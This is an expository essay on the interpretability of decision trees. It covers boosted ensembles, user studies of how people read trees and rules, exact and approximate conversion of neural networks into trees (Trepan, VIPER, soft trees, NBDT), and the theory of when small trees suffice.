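In boosting, the first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree learns to correct the remaining errors, and the model adds up all their answers. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives the example of a boosted model with 100 trees, each up to three tests deep. Each tree has at most seven tests and eight leaves and is about as easy to read as the one for umbrellas. But the whole model can have up to 700 tests. To work out one answer by hand, a person would go through up to 300 of them and add 100 numbers, since each leaf contains only a small correction to the answer.

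The depth of the trees matters as well as their number. If every tree had one test, the model would be a sum of separate effects, and someone could draw one graph per variable, however many trees there were. With three tests, the effect of age may depend on income and employment in one tree and on other variables in the next, so no single graph can show the full effect of age.

Depth is useful when one variable changes the effect of another, but it can also make up for mistakes in how someone set up the model. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* shows this with artificial data. In one experiment, the models had to predict the number of heads in ten coin flips, plus noise, so no flip changed the effect of another. At a low learning rate, which makes each tree's correction small, three-test trees had an average error of 0.85 and one-test trees 1.09. At the best learning rate for each, the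 one-test trees did better, with 0.79 against 0.82, so the extra depth had only been compensating for too little training.

Using the wrong arithmetic has the same effect. Suppose small and big red gems cost $100 and $300, and small and big blue ones cost $200 and $600. A model that adds effects needs an interaction, because being big adds $200 to the price of a red gem and $400 to that of a blue one. A model that multiplies effects needs only two facts: blue doubles the price and big triples it. Artificial examples can't show how often this happens in practice, but they show that a deep ensemble's success doesn't prove the problem is complicated.

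### Where a small tree is enough

Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It appeared in her 2019 article against black boxes:

```
if aged 18–20 and male:                       predict arrest
else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences:   predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:           predict arrest
else:                                         predict no arrest
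```

A list like this is a very narrow tree. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that can use more than 100 pieces of information about a person.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that such results are normal for tabular data with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if people with identical records can end up differently, as with arrests or loan defaults. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones, and it makes a large share of those simpler models about equally good. When there are very many good models, some are likely to be simple. So although having many good models makes any one tree a poor guide to the world, it is also a reason to expect that a readable tree exists.

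She also thinks Breiman underrated trees because he judged them by CART, which chooses one split at a time. Modern programs can find the best small tree for many data sets in seconds or minutes. McTavish and colleagues likewise say that well-optimised single trees can approach the accuracy of ensembles, though they add that ensembles are often the most accurate models for tabular data.

Rudin supports her argument with some experience rather than new measurements. In one project, her team tried to predict manhole fires in New York, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear model. Because the engineers could understand the linear model, they spotted problems in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions. She also quotes Bruce Hoadley, a designer of credit scores, who found that a simple scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000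 weights.

The comparison by Good and colleagues gives some idea of where her argument holds. The numbers in brackets are the average number of tests in the whole model:

| Data set | Logistic regression | Single tree | Random forest | Boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 94.7% (6) | 94.7% (720) | 94.7% (430) |
| Heart disease | 82.2% | 70.7% (14) | 80.2% (4,800) | 79.2% (790) |
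| Breast tumours | 97.4% | 93.5% (13) | 96.5% (1,900) | 96.8% (270) |
| Car ratings | 92.6% | 97.7% (95) | 96.4% (23,000) | 99.4% (4,500) |
| Handwritten digits | 95.2% | 96.4% (320) | 99.3% (38,000) | 99.1% (8,500) |

For heart disease, a simple model other than the tree was the most accurate of the four, as Rudin would predict. The single trees came from an ordinary learner, so optimised trees might have done better. They would still have had to approximate slanted boundaries with horizontal and vertical steps, and the success of logistic regression on the tumours suggests that this was part of the problem there. For the digits, the single tree had 320 tests, too many to read, and still made about five times as many errors as the forest.

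Recognizing digits differs from predicting arrests because the outcome is hardly noisy. An image that looks like a 7 is nearly always a 7. Rudin expects complex models to do better on problems with so little noise, and on images they clearly do. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) let each test in a tree scan the image for a learned pattern, much as one layer of an image network does. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, these trees beat other tree methods by a wide margin but fell well short of deep networks. The researchers suspect that the task needs patterns built out of other patterns over several layers, which a single test of this kind can't provide.

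## Experiments with people who read trees

The claim that people can follow a small tree or rule list has so far rested on the model's size or its builders' judgement. Several research groups have tested the claim by giving people models and measuring what they could do with them.

The results depend on what the readers are trying to do. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to recompute the score to check it, and to know whether it would change if one fact about the client were slightly different. She may also suspect that the model is wrong about people like her client. The judge, however, wants to make better decisions with the score than without it.

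### Working out the answer

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units per hidden layer. The data were artificial and the input variables had names like a and b, so general knowledge was no help. People saw each tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a step-by-step worksheet of every multiplication and addition. They then had to give the model's answer again with one input value changed. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

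| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Case with one value changed | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

(The percentages cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.)

People did best with trees, but nearly a quarter still got the first answer wrong, even though following a tree takes no arithmetic. The networks were only somewhat larger than the umbrella network, yet four in ten people got the wrong answer, and some spent more than half an hour on it. Since half of all guesses are right, a score of 60% could mean that only about 20% of people worked out the network's answer and the rest guessed. The same correction gives 27% for logistic regression and 54% for trees. The correction is rough because someone can make an arithmetic mistake and still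 end up on the right side of the threshold.

Readers in another experiment were much better at following trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 researchers, university staff and students in computing. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. When asked to classify an animal, the readers were right 97.6% of the time and took 18 seconds on average. They knew more about computing than the readers in the other experiment, had to get a practice question right before they could start, and were reading about feathers and fins instead of a and b. Some of the trees in the other experiment were also deeper, with paths of ten or more tests. With so many differences, we can't tell which mattered most.

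People can also see how a model works and still find its predictions hard to anticipate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a linear model that estimates the prices of New York apartments. One group saw a version with two variables (number of bathrooms and floor area), and another saw a version with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

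After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the two weights came closest, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices.

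### Asking what would change the answer

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people with a tree answered the second question as well as the first. This makes sense, because a reader can start again at the top and follow the new path. With a network, their accuracy was 54%, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones, so they had to work out how a change in one input would pass through every unit. For all three models, they spent much less time on the second question than on the first, which suggests they were trying to reason from the old calculation rather than redo it.

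"What if" questions about a tree become harder when readers have to work out the change themselves. Piltaver and colleagues asked people what it would take for a tree to put an animal in a different class. They had to say which facts about the animal would have to change, which would have to stay the same, and which were irrelevant. The share of correct answers fell to 87.7%, and the average time rose to 27 seconds.

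Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, found a similar difference with sets of if-then rules. People made more mistakes when judging whether replacing one fact would change a recommendation than when working out a recommendation from the rules. The researchers connect the first task with checking a model for fairness by asking whether a person of another race or gender would have received the same answer.

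### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage and colleagues ran six online experiments, with 150 people each, to find out what a learner should limit to keep its rules readable. The rules described which foods an alien likes in various situations, or which medicines treat its symptoms, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of items in each rule's conclusion, the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that the rules used as a unit), and how often the relevant conditions appeared.

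| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

New concepts clearly slowed readers the most. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the effect of repetition in neither. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so readers probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer.

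Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a rule used a named new concept that they had to look up in a separate definition than when it spelled out the concept's conditions. In the chess study, names such as "double attack" made the trees readable, but chess players already knew what those names meant. Readers of the alien rules had to learn each concept on the spot and then had little use for it. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made rules quicker to apply. They suggest testing whether named concepts become easier to use when they are familiar or appear more often. If so, a learner that invents its own concepts may shorten its rules without making them easier to read.

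The finding about repetition matters for trees because they often repeat tests in separate branches. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule sets have tried hard to reduce overlap between rules, and conclude that designers should pay more attention to length and new concepts. But repeated tests also make the whole tree larger, and the experiments with rules can't show that this is harmless.

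The length of the path through the tree mattered most. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed only in the depth of the deepest leaf a reader had to find to answer them. In the classification task, greater depth made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated the deeper question as harder in 16. The total number of leaves mattered less, and made little difference when the necessary leaf was near the top. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a tree and the length of a path.

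People were also slower and less accurate at checking whether a tree agreed with a statement when the statement was worded negatively rather than positively. This effect was larger than the effect of adding depth, leaves or branches. A learner that counts only tests and leaves would not account for it.

Trees may not be the best notation. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with two kinds of rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their answers. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables.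 Gaines had blamed the tree notation for the trouble with chess trees, and this experiment at least confirms that notation matters. But tables can grow quickly, since a table of ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 entries unless some combinations can share one.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

People often say they want a readable model so they can catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the second and third bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Someone who understood the model should have been able to see that this was absurd.

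In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights corrected the model's estimate less than those who didn't, and the second experiment had the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's estimate. The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the weights had overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Participants also had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own, and a good guess may have fixed a price in their minds that was too high.

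The third experiment, with 1,000 people, fits this explanation. Participants priced all the apartments before they learned there was a model, so they had already looked at the rooms and had their own price to go back to. This time, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people no longer had to guess the model's estimate, and half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated estimate, as before. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. This suggests that distraction at least partly explains the difference and is easy to remedy. A program could flag unusual cases or ask people for their own estimate first.

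Looking inside a model can still help people find its faults. The researchers themselves had found the fault by looking at the weights, since anyone who thinks about $350,000 per bathroom can work out which apartments the model will overprice. Lage and colleagues recall a similar, well-known medical case, in which a model for patients with pneumonia had learned that asthma was linked to a lower risk of death. Careful inspection of the model revealed that this was because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. In both cases, specialists were studying the model as a whole rather than pricing an apartment or treating a patient. A person in the middle of such a decision may be better off with fewer details on the screen.

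None of the experiments tested whether people could find a fault in a tree. The closest task was the hardest one in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, where readers had to spot an unusual property within a class, such as a bird being unable to fly. Only 72.8% of the answers were right. An auditor looking for a strange rule in a bank's tree has a similar task, but doesn't know in advance which class to look at.

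### Making a better decision

In the first two experiments, people estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately with the apartment model than without a model. They would have done better still by copying its estimates, since their adjustments made the results worse on average. People didn't adjust less when the model was easier to understand. Those who saw a model with two weights stayed no closer to its estimates than those who had a model with eight weights and couldn't see them.

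The third experiment checked this with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $600,000, sees the model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000, the weight is 200,000/400,000 = 0.5. A weight of 1 means adopting the model's estimate. The researchers again found no significant difference between the simple visible model and the complicated hidden one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert made no significant difference either.

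The result concerns one linear model and one kind of decision, and the details of the model may have influenced it. People who saw the two-variable version could also see six facts it ignored, and may reasonably have thought it too crude. The eight-variable version gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which compensated for the number of bedrooms but looks like a mistake. A tree would have presented the same information differently. Still, people in these experiments could predict the simple model's output better but were no better at using the model, so success at predicting a model's output is not good evidence of success at using it.

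### Whether people prefer what they read best

Readers judge fairly well how much work a model will be. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, the questions that people rated as harder also took them longer, and Lage and colleagues found much the same with rules. The students who did best with decision tables also preferred them.

When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to rate whole trees, the ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves across 11 trees. Over 90% preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10. But when the same people answered questions, the depth of the leaf they needed mattered more than the number of leaves. People who rate a tree have no particular question in mind, so they judge it by its overall size.

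On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a diagram to plain text by 2.31 points. This preference was stronger than their preference for the tree with 4 leaves over the one with 10 (1.92). They also preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones, by 1.54. They disagreed about whether a shallow tree with three branches at each test was better than a deeper one with two, and those with strong views were evenly divided.

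Preferences are a poorer guide to decisions. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the model with two visible weights than in the one with eight hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Lage and colleagues also mention a 2015 study of systems that advise on medical decisions, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. A hospital that asked its staff which model they trusted and chose that one could therefore end up with more errors.

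### What students and online workers can't show

Most of these researchers deliberately kept readers from relying on prior knowledge, for example by asking about aliens or calling variables a and b. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it excludes the familiar concepts that helped readers in the chess study. It also prevents readers from using expertise to spot errors, as a cardiologist might when a threshold is medically absurd.

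The participants were unusual in other ways. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367. They excluded the rest mostly for failing the practice questions, so their results describe people who can already handle logical rules. Online workers usually receive a fixed payment, so they earn more per hour if they answer quickly. The participants also did not have to defend a wrong answer to a patient or a court, or use the same model every day for a year.

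Experience helps people read trees. Piltaver and colleagues compared people who had doctorates in data mining with students who had taken at least an introductory course. Both groups did well at classifying animals. When they had to say which facts would change the answer, the experts were right 96% of the time and the students 83%. When they had to find an unusual property, the experts were right 89% of the time and the students 64%. An experiment that tests only students may therefore underestimate what practised readers can do, especially on harder tasks. Unlike these experts, though, a doctor or loan officer usually knows the subject of the tree but little about trees.

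### Whether there is a size limit

The experiments don't establish a number of tests or leaves beyond which a tree is no longer readable. Shapiro's limit was seven tests, and the hardest questions in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues also required a leaf at depth seven. Classification accuracy hadn't fallen at that depth, so the survey can't show whether it would have fallen at eight or at twenty. With rules, accuracy didn't clearly fall as the number of rules increased from two to ten.

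Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations to reach an answer. But only their largest networks needed that many, so the difficulty may have come from the kind of model rather than the number of operations. They count three operations per test plus two, so a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. A limit of 100 would allow a path of up to 32 tests, but in their data, accuracy on trees was already declining at much lower operation counts.

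A single size limit for understandable trees is also implausible, because the limit depends on the task. Classification was nearly perfect with trees of no more than 11 leaves, but students who had to find an unusual property in trees of that size failed about a third of the time. A limit suited to looking up one answer would be far too high for an audit.

We would expect a gradual decline if people simply make occasional slips. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance of taking the wrong branch at each test and never recovers from a mistake. The chance of reaching the right leaf is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, after ten tests, and about 67% after forty. The tree does not suddenly become unreadable at any point on this curve, and a reader who checks each path twice could manage much longer paths.

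## What happens when a neural network is turned into a decision tree

People in these experiments followed trees more reliably than networks, which is a reason to train a network for its accuracy and then convert it into a tree for people to read. Many networks can be converted exactly, but the resulting tree is usually no easier to read than the network. Most research has focused on smaller trees that only approximate a network.

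### An exact conversion

The exact method suits networks of ReLU units. Each unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the remaining steps only multiply by fixed weights and add, so the network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units with the sums

s₁ = x + y
s₂ = x − y
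s₃ = x + 2y − 3

The network's output is relu(s₁) + relu(s₂) − relu(s₃). If x is 1 and y is 2, the sums are 3, −1 and 2. The first and third units are on, and the output is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Whenever only these two units are on, the output is (x + y) − (x + 2y − 3) = 3 − y.

To get a tree, we test the units one after another and write the matching formula at each leaf:

```
x + y > 0?
   yes:  x − y > 0?
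            yes:  x + 2y > 3?
                     yes:  x − 2y + 3
                     no:   2x
            no:   x + 2y > 3?
                     yes:  3 − y
                     no:   x + y
   no:   x − y > 0?
            yes:  x − y
            no:   x + 2y > 3?
                     yes:  3 − x − 2y
                     no:   0
```

Each path corresponds to one pattern of on and off units. Three units have eight such patterns, but the tree has only seven leaves. When x + y is not positive and x is larger than y, x + 2y is always below 3, so the third unit is off and the tree doesn't need to test it. Each unit switches on at a straight line on a graph of x and y, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

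*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes this conversion for networks with any number of layers. The sum in a second-layer unit depends on which first-layer units are on, so the tests lower in the tree differ from branch to branch, but each test still uses a weighted sum of the original inputs.

In one example, Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but only five remained after pruning the paths that no value of x could follow. Each leaf's formula is a straight line, and the lines meet at x = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. A reader can see that the network missed the symmetry of x² and that it will fail badly outside the training range. Above 1 the formula is 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 32 for x = 10 instead of 100. The conversion helps here only because there is one input, so each test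 on a weighted sum is equivalent to comparing x with a threshold.

### Why the exact tree is unreadable

With two inputs, n units in one hidden layer create at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions, which is 7 for three units and 326 for 25. More inputs allow more patterns, and with at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur. A digit recogniser the size of Burrell's, with 64 pixels and 25 hidden relu units, could therefore need a tree with 2²⁵ leaves, or about 34 million. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units would already produce 2⁶⁴ branches. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee describe this exponential growth as an advantage of networks, because M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

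A single path through the tree is no easier to follow than the network. It is essentially the network's own calculation with yes-or-no questions added between the steps. In the digit tree, a case goes through 25 tests, each based on a weighted sum of 64 pixels. The tests take 1,600 multiplications and the ten formulas at the leaf take another 640, for a total of 2,240, compared with 1,850 in the network.

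A model can therefore have the form of a tree without being readable. The small trees in earlier sections were readable because they had few tests and each test used one variable that meant something to the reader. Converting a network into a tree guarantees neither of these properties. If the network's units use a smooth function such as the sigmoid, an exact tree would need infinitely many branches, and Aytekin admits that such a tree may not be useful.

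But most leaves of a huge exact tree never receive a case. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds only the branches that training cases reach, and can add others later if new cases need them. With 50,000 training cases, such a tree starts with at most 50,000 leaves, however many units the network has. On three small data sets, the method's running time grew roughly with the number of hidden units to the power 1.4, compared with the power 19 for an earlier exact method. By the paper's extrapolation, converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, though it could need hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

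Monke and colleagues concede that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to an answer, and report that popular methods for estimating these contributions give different results. They also note that "importance" has several meanings, so some of the disagreement may be about definitions. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) likewise matches each decision of a network to a path in an equivalent tree.

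### Small trees that imitate a network

If an exact tree is too big, one can train a small tree, called a surrogate, to give the same answers as the network in most cases. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its agreement with the network, meaning the share of test cases on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented Trepan, the best-known early program for turning a neural network into a decision tree. A program that learns a tree directly from data has very few cases left when it chooses the lowest tests. To avoid this problem, before choosing a test, Trepan generates enough artificial cases that satisfy the earlier tests on the path to bring the total to at least 1,000, and runs the network on each case to get an answer. It then extends the tree where doing so seems likely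 to most improve the tree's agreement with the network.

Trepan's tests can also have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". An ordinary tree needs 19 tests to express "at least three of these five conditions hold", which Trepan can express in one. Craven and Shavlik capped Trepan's trees at 15 tests and compared them with trees from C4.5.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy (tests) | Trepan accuracy (tests) | Trepan's agreement with network |
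|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% (17.5) | 81.8% (11.8) | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% (11.2) | 87.6% (9.2) | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% (155) | 91.4% (10) | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% (20.1) | 90.8% (11.2) | 95.9% |

The surrogate trees were between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. The ten tests for protein-coding DNA contain 36 conditions in total, so the number of tests understates their complexity. Craven and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by counting tests and conditions, and did not test the trees with readers.

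*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) applies the idea to images, where a test on one pixel is nearly useless. Each test in the tree uses a filter, which is a weighted sum of all the pixels, and a sigmoid turns that sum into a probability of going right rather than left. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree takes its answer from the leaf the image is most likely to reach. Training adjusts all the filters at once, using a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities. The network's probabilities contain information that the labels lack, such as that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8.

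On handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight tests per path reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%, so the better tree still made about four times as many errors. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often that tree and the network agreed, but the accuracies imply between 96.0% and 97.5% of the test images.

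A full tree of this depth has 255 filters, and a reader must interpret eight of them to follow one answer. The filters are pictures of weights, like the blotches in Burrell's digit network, but their place in the tree helps the reader interpret them. In a smaller tree that Frosst and Hinton printed, one of the lowest filters only separates 3 from 8, and it responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Filters near the top have no such simple function. Averaging over all the leaves would make the tree slightly more accurate, but then every filter would affect every answer.

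### Trees that control a machine

A surrogate can also imitate a control policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in every situation. Small mistakes matter more here, because one bad action can lead the tree into situations that were not in its training data. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this problem with a method called VIPER. The tree chooses the actions, VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and a new tree is trained on all the records so far. VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action does more harm.

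| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The weighting made the trees much smaller. An older method without it needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score at Atari Pong. The trees also received convenient variables, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of screen pixels.

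The researchers wanted trees that a computer could check, and 769 nodes is small enough for that but far too many for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the rule behind a VIPER tree's action but can't simulate the deep trees. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. But some of it is necessary, since *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that the extracted policy performs poorly when a tree can't approximate the network well.

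### Agreement without the right reasons

A surrogate can agree with a network on nearly every case and still misrepresent how the network decides. Suppose that a network rejects loan applicants who are behind on other debts and approves everyone else, and that 200 of 1,000 past applicants were behind. Of these 200, 190 also had a short credit history, as did ten applicants who were not behind. A tree that rejects everyone with a short credit history disagrees with the network on only 20 applicants, so its agreement score is 98%. Yet the network doesn't use credit history. An applicant who trusts the tree may spend years building a longer history, only to be rejected again for still being behind on other debts.

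More cases of the same kind won't expose the mistake, because the two variables vary together in all of them. Exposing it requires cases where they vary separately, as they do to some extent in Trepan's artificial cases. Agreement scores can also be high simply because the network usually gives the same answer. If a network answers "no" 95% of the time, a tree with no tests that always answers "no" has an agreement score of 95%.

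Even when the tree and the network use the same variables, they may use them differently. Frosst and Hinton say their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. They propose using the tree itself to make the predictions, so its paths truly explain its answers, though it makes more errors than the network. Rudin objected to the practice of letting the network make the decisions and using the tree only to explain them, where the explanation may not match how the network decided.

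Even a few disagreements between a surrogate tree and its network can matter, as VIPER's simplified Pong shows. The 31-node tree and the network both had perfect average scores over 50 games. But when Bastani and colleagues used a logic program to search for starting positions from which the tree could lose, they found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. The network did not make this mistake. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and because the tree was simple, they could then prove in under five seconds that it never loses. Nobody could prove the same of the network, which may have had other faults, so anyone who needed a guarantee would have had to use the tree.

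They also proved that a policy can agree more often with the best policy and still perform worse. In an invented task, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off at the right moment to collect a reward. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. Another policy walks right and disagrees with it almost everywhere, but collects a different reward that is nearly as large.

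### Networks trained to resemble a small tree

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network close to a small tree. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, changed the training itself, so that it minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length

The path length is the average number of nodes a case visits in a tree that imitates the network. A larger λ pushes the network towards rules that a short tree can express. Backpropagation can't use the path length directly, because growing a tree involves discrete choices. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used that estimate when training the first network.

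They tested the method on records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, records of people with HIV, and recorded speech. When the imitating trees had to be small, networks trained with the method predicted better than networks with standard penalties on their weights, and better than trees learned from the data alone. In an artificial task, they had about a 0.9 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one when the average path through the imitating tree was ten nodes. Networks with the standard penalties needed average paths of more than 25 nodes to do as well. Seven of ten training runs on that task led to the same tree when the method's penalty was strong, but the trees varied widely when it was weak.

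On the real data, the trees agreed with their networks on between 81% and 93% of test cases. Wu and colleagues don't aim for perfect agreement, because they want the network to do better than the tree on difficult cases. But the disagreement makes the tree hard to use as an explanation of the network. A specialist in sepsis found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible, since it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital, which had the lowest agreement (81%), puzzled him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. These odd predictions might have come from the network, from gaps in the hospital's data, or from the tree's failure to imitate the network, and a reader can't tell which from the tree alone.

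### Replacing only the last layer

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) keeps most of the network and turns only its final layer into a tree. In a network that classifies images, the final layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "plane". The method pairs the classes with the most similar weights, averages each pair's weights, and repeats this until all the classes join in one tree. Each test in the tree compares the network's internal activity with the averaged weights on the two sides and gives each side a probability. The method multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the most probable leaf, so later tests can outweigh an uncertain choice near the top.

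The tree needs one leaf per class, so it needs nine tests for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It is about as accurate as the original network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the tree reached 76.60% and the network 77.23%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the tree reached 82.97% and the network 82.09%. Achieving this accuracy required further training with a penalty for the tree's mistakes. Without the penalty, a smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.92% to 61.93%.

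The tree produces the model's answers, so the two always agree. But the tree explains only how the model chooses between classes at the end. The earlier layers, which compute the activity that the tree tests, are as opaque as before.

The names of the tests are also guesses. Wan and colleagues took each name from WordNet, a database of nouns arranged by meaning, by finding the narrowest category that covers all the classes below the test. If these are "dog" and "cat", the test is called "mammal". But the network may have grouped the classes by something that isn't a kind of object, such as a cylindrical shape or a watery background, for which WordNet has no suitable entry. The "animal or vehicle" test was right 74.8% of the time on images of 71 classes that were not in the training data, so its name is informative but far from exact.

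In another test, people saw three images at a time, each with its path minus the final step, and had to pick the one the model had got wrong. They picked correctly in 237 of 600 attempts, compared with 87 when they instead saw a picture of influential pixels and the class probabilities. Guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the paths helped only a little, and the pictures seem to have misled people.

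### When a small tree can come close

These experiments can't tell us whether a small tree failed because none exists or because the learner didn't find it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied the first possibility. They considered a target that answers yes or no, such as a trained network, and a fixed family of tests that the tree may use. They then asked how deep the tree must be for every possible distribution of cases. If the tests are simple in a technical sense that covers both thresholds and weighted sums, there are only three possibilities:

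- For some distributions, no tree gets close to the target, however large it is.
- Some tree always gets as close as we like, but no limit on depth holds for all distributions, even if we fix the accuracy.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Suppose a tree must decide whether a point lies inside a disk. If its tests can use only the horizontal position, it can't distinguish a point inside the disk from one directly above it, so it can't approximate the disk well. If its tests can use any straight line, it can surround the disk with a polygon, but it needs more and more sides as cases fall closer to the edge. If no cases fall in a narrow ring around the disk, a polygon whose sides lie within the ring makes no mistakes. For a ring a tenth as wide as the disk's radius, eight sides, and therefore eight tests, are enough.

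Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two possibilities. Bressan and colleagues proved that if a depth limit that grows slowly as we demand more accuracy holds for all distributions, a constant limit does too. For more complicated families of tests, they could show only that the depth grows at most logarithmically, and they leave open whether it has to grow at all. The lender's rule that income must exceed debt belongs to the second group if each test uses one variable, because the staircase needs more steps as applicants cluster closer to the diagonal.

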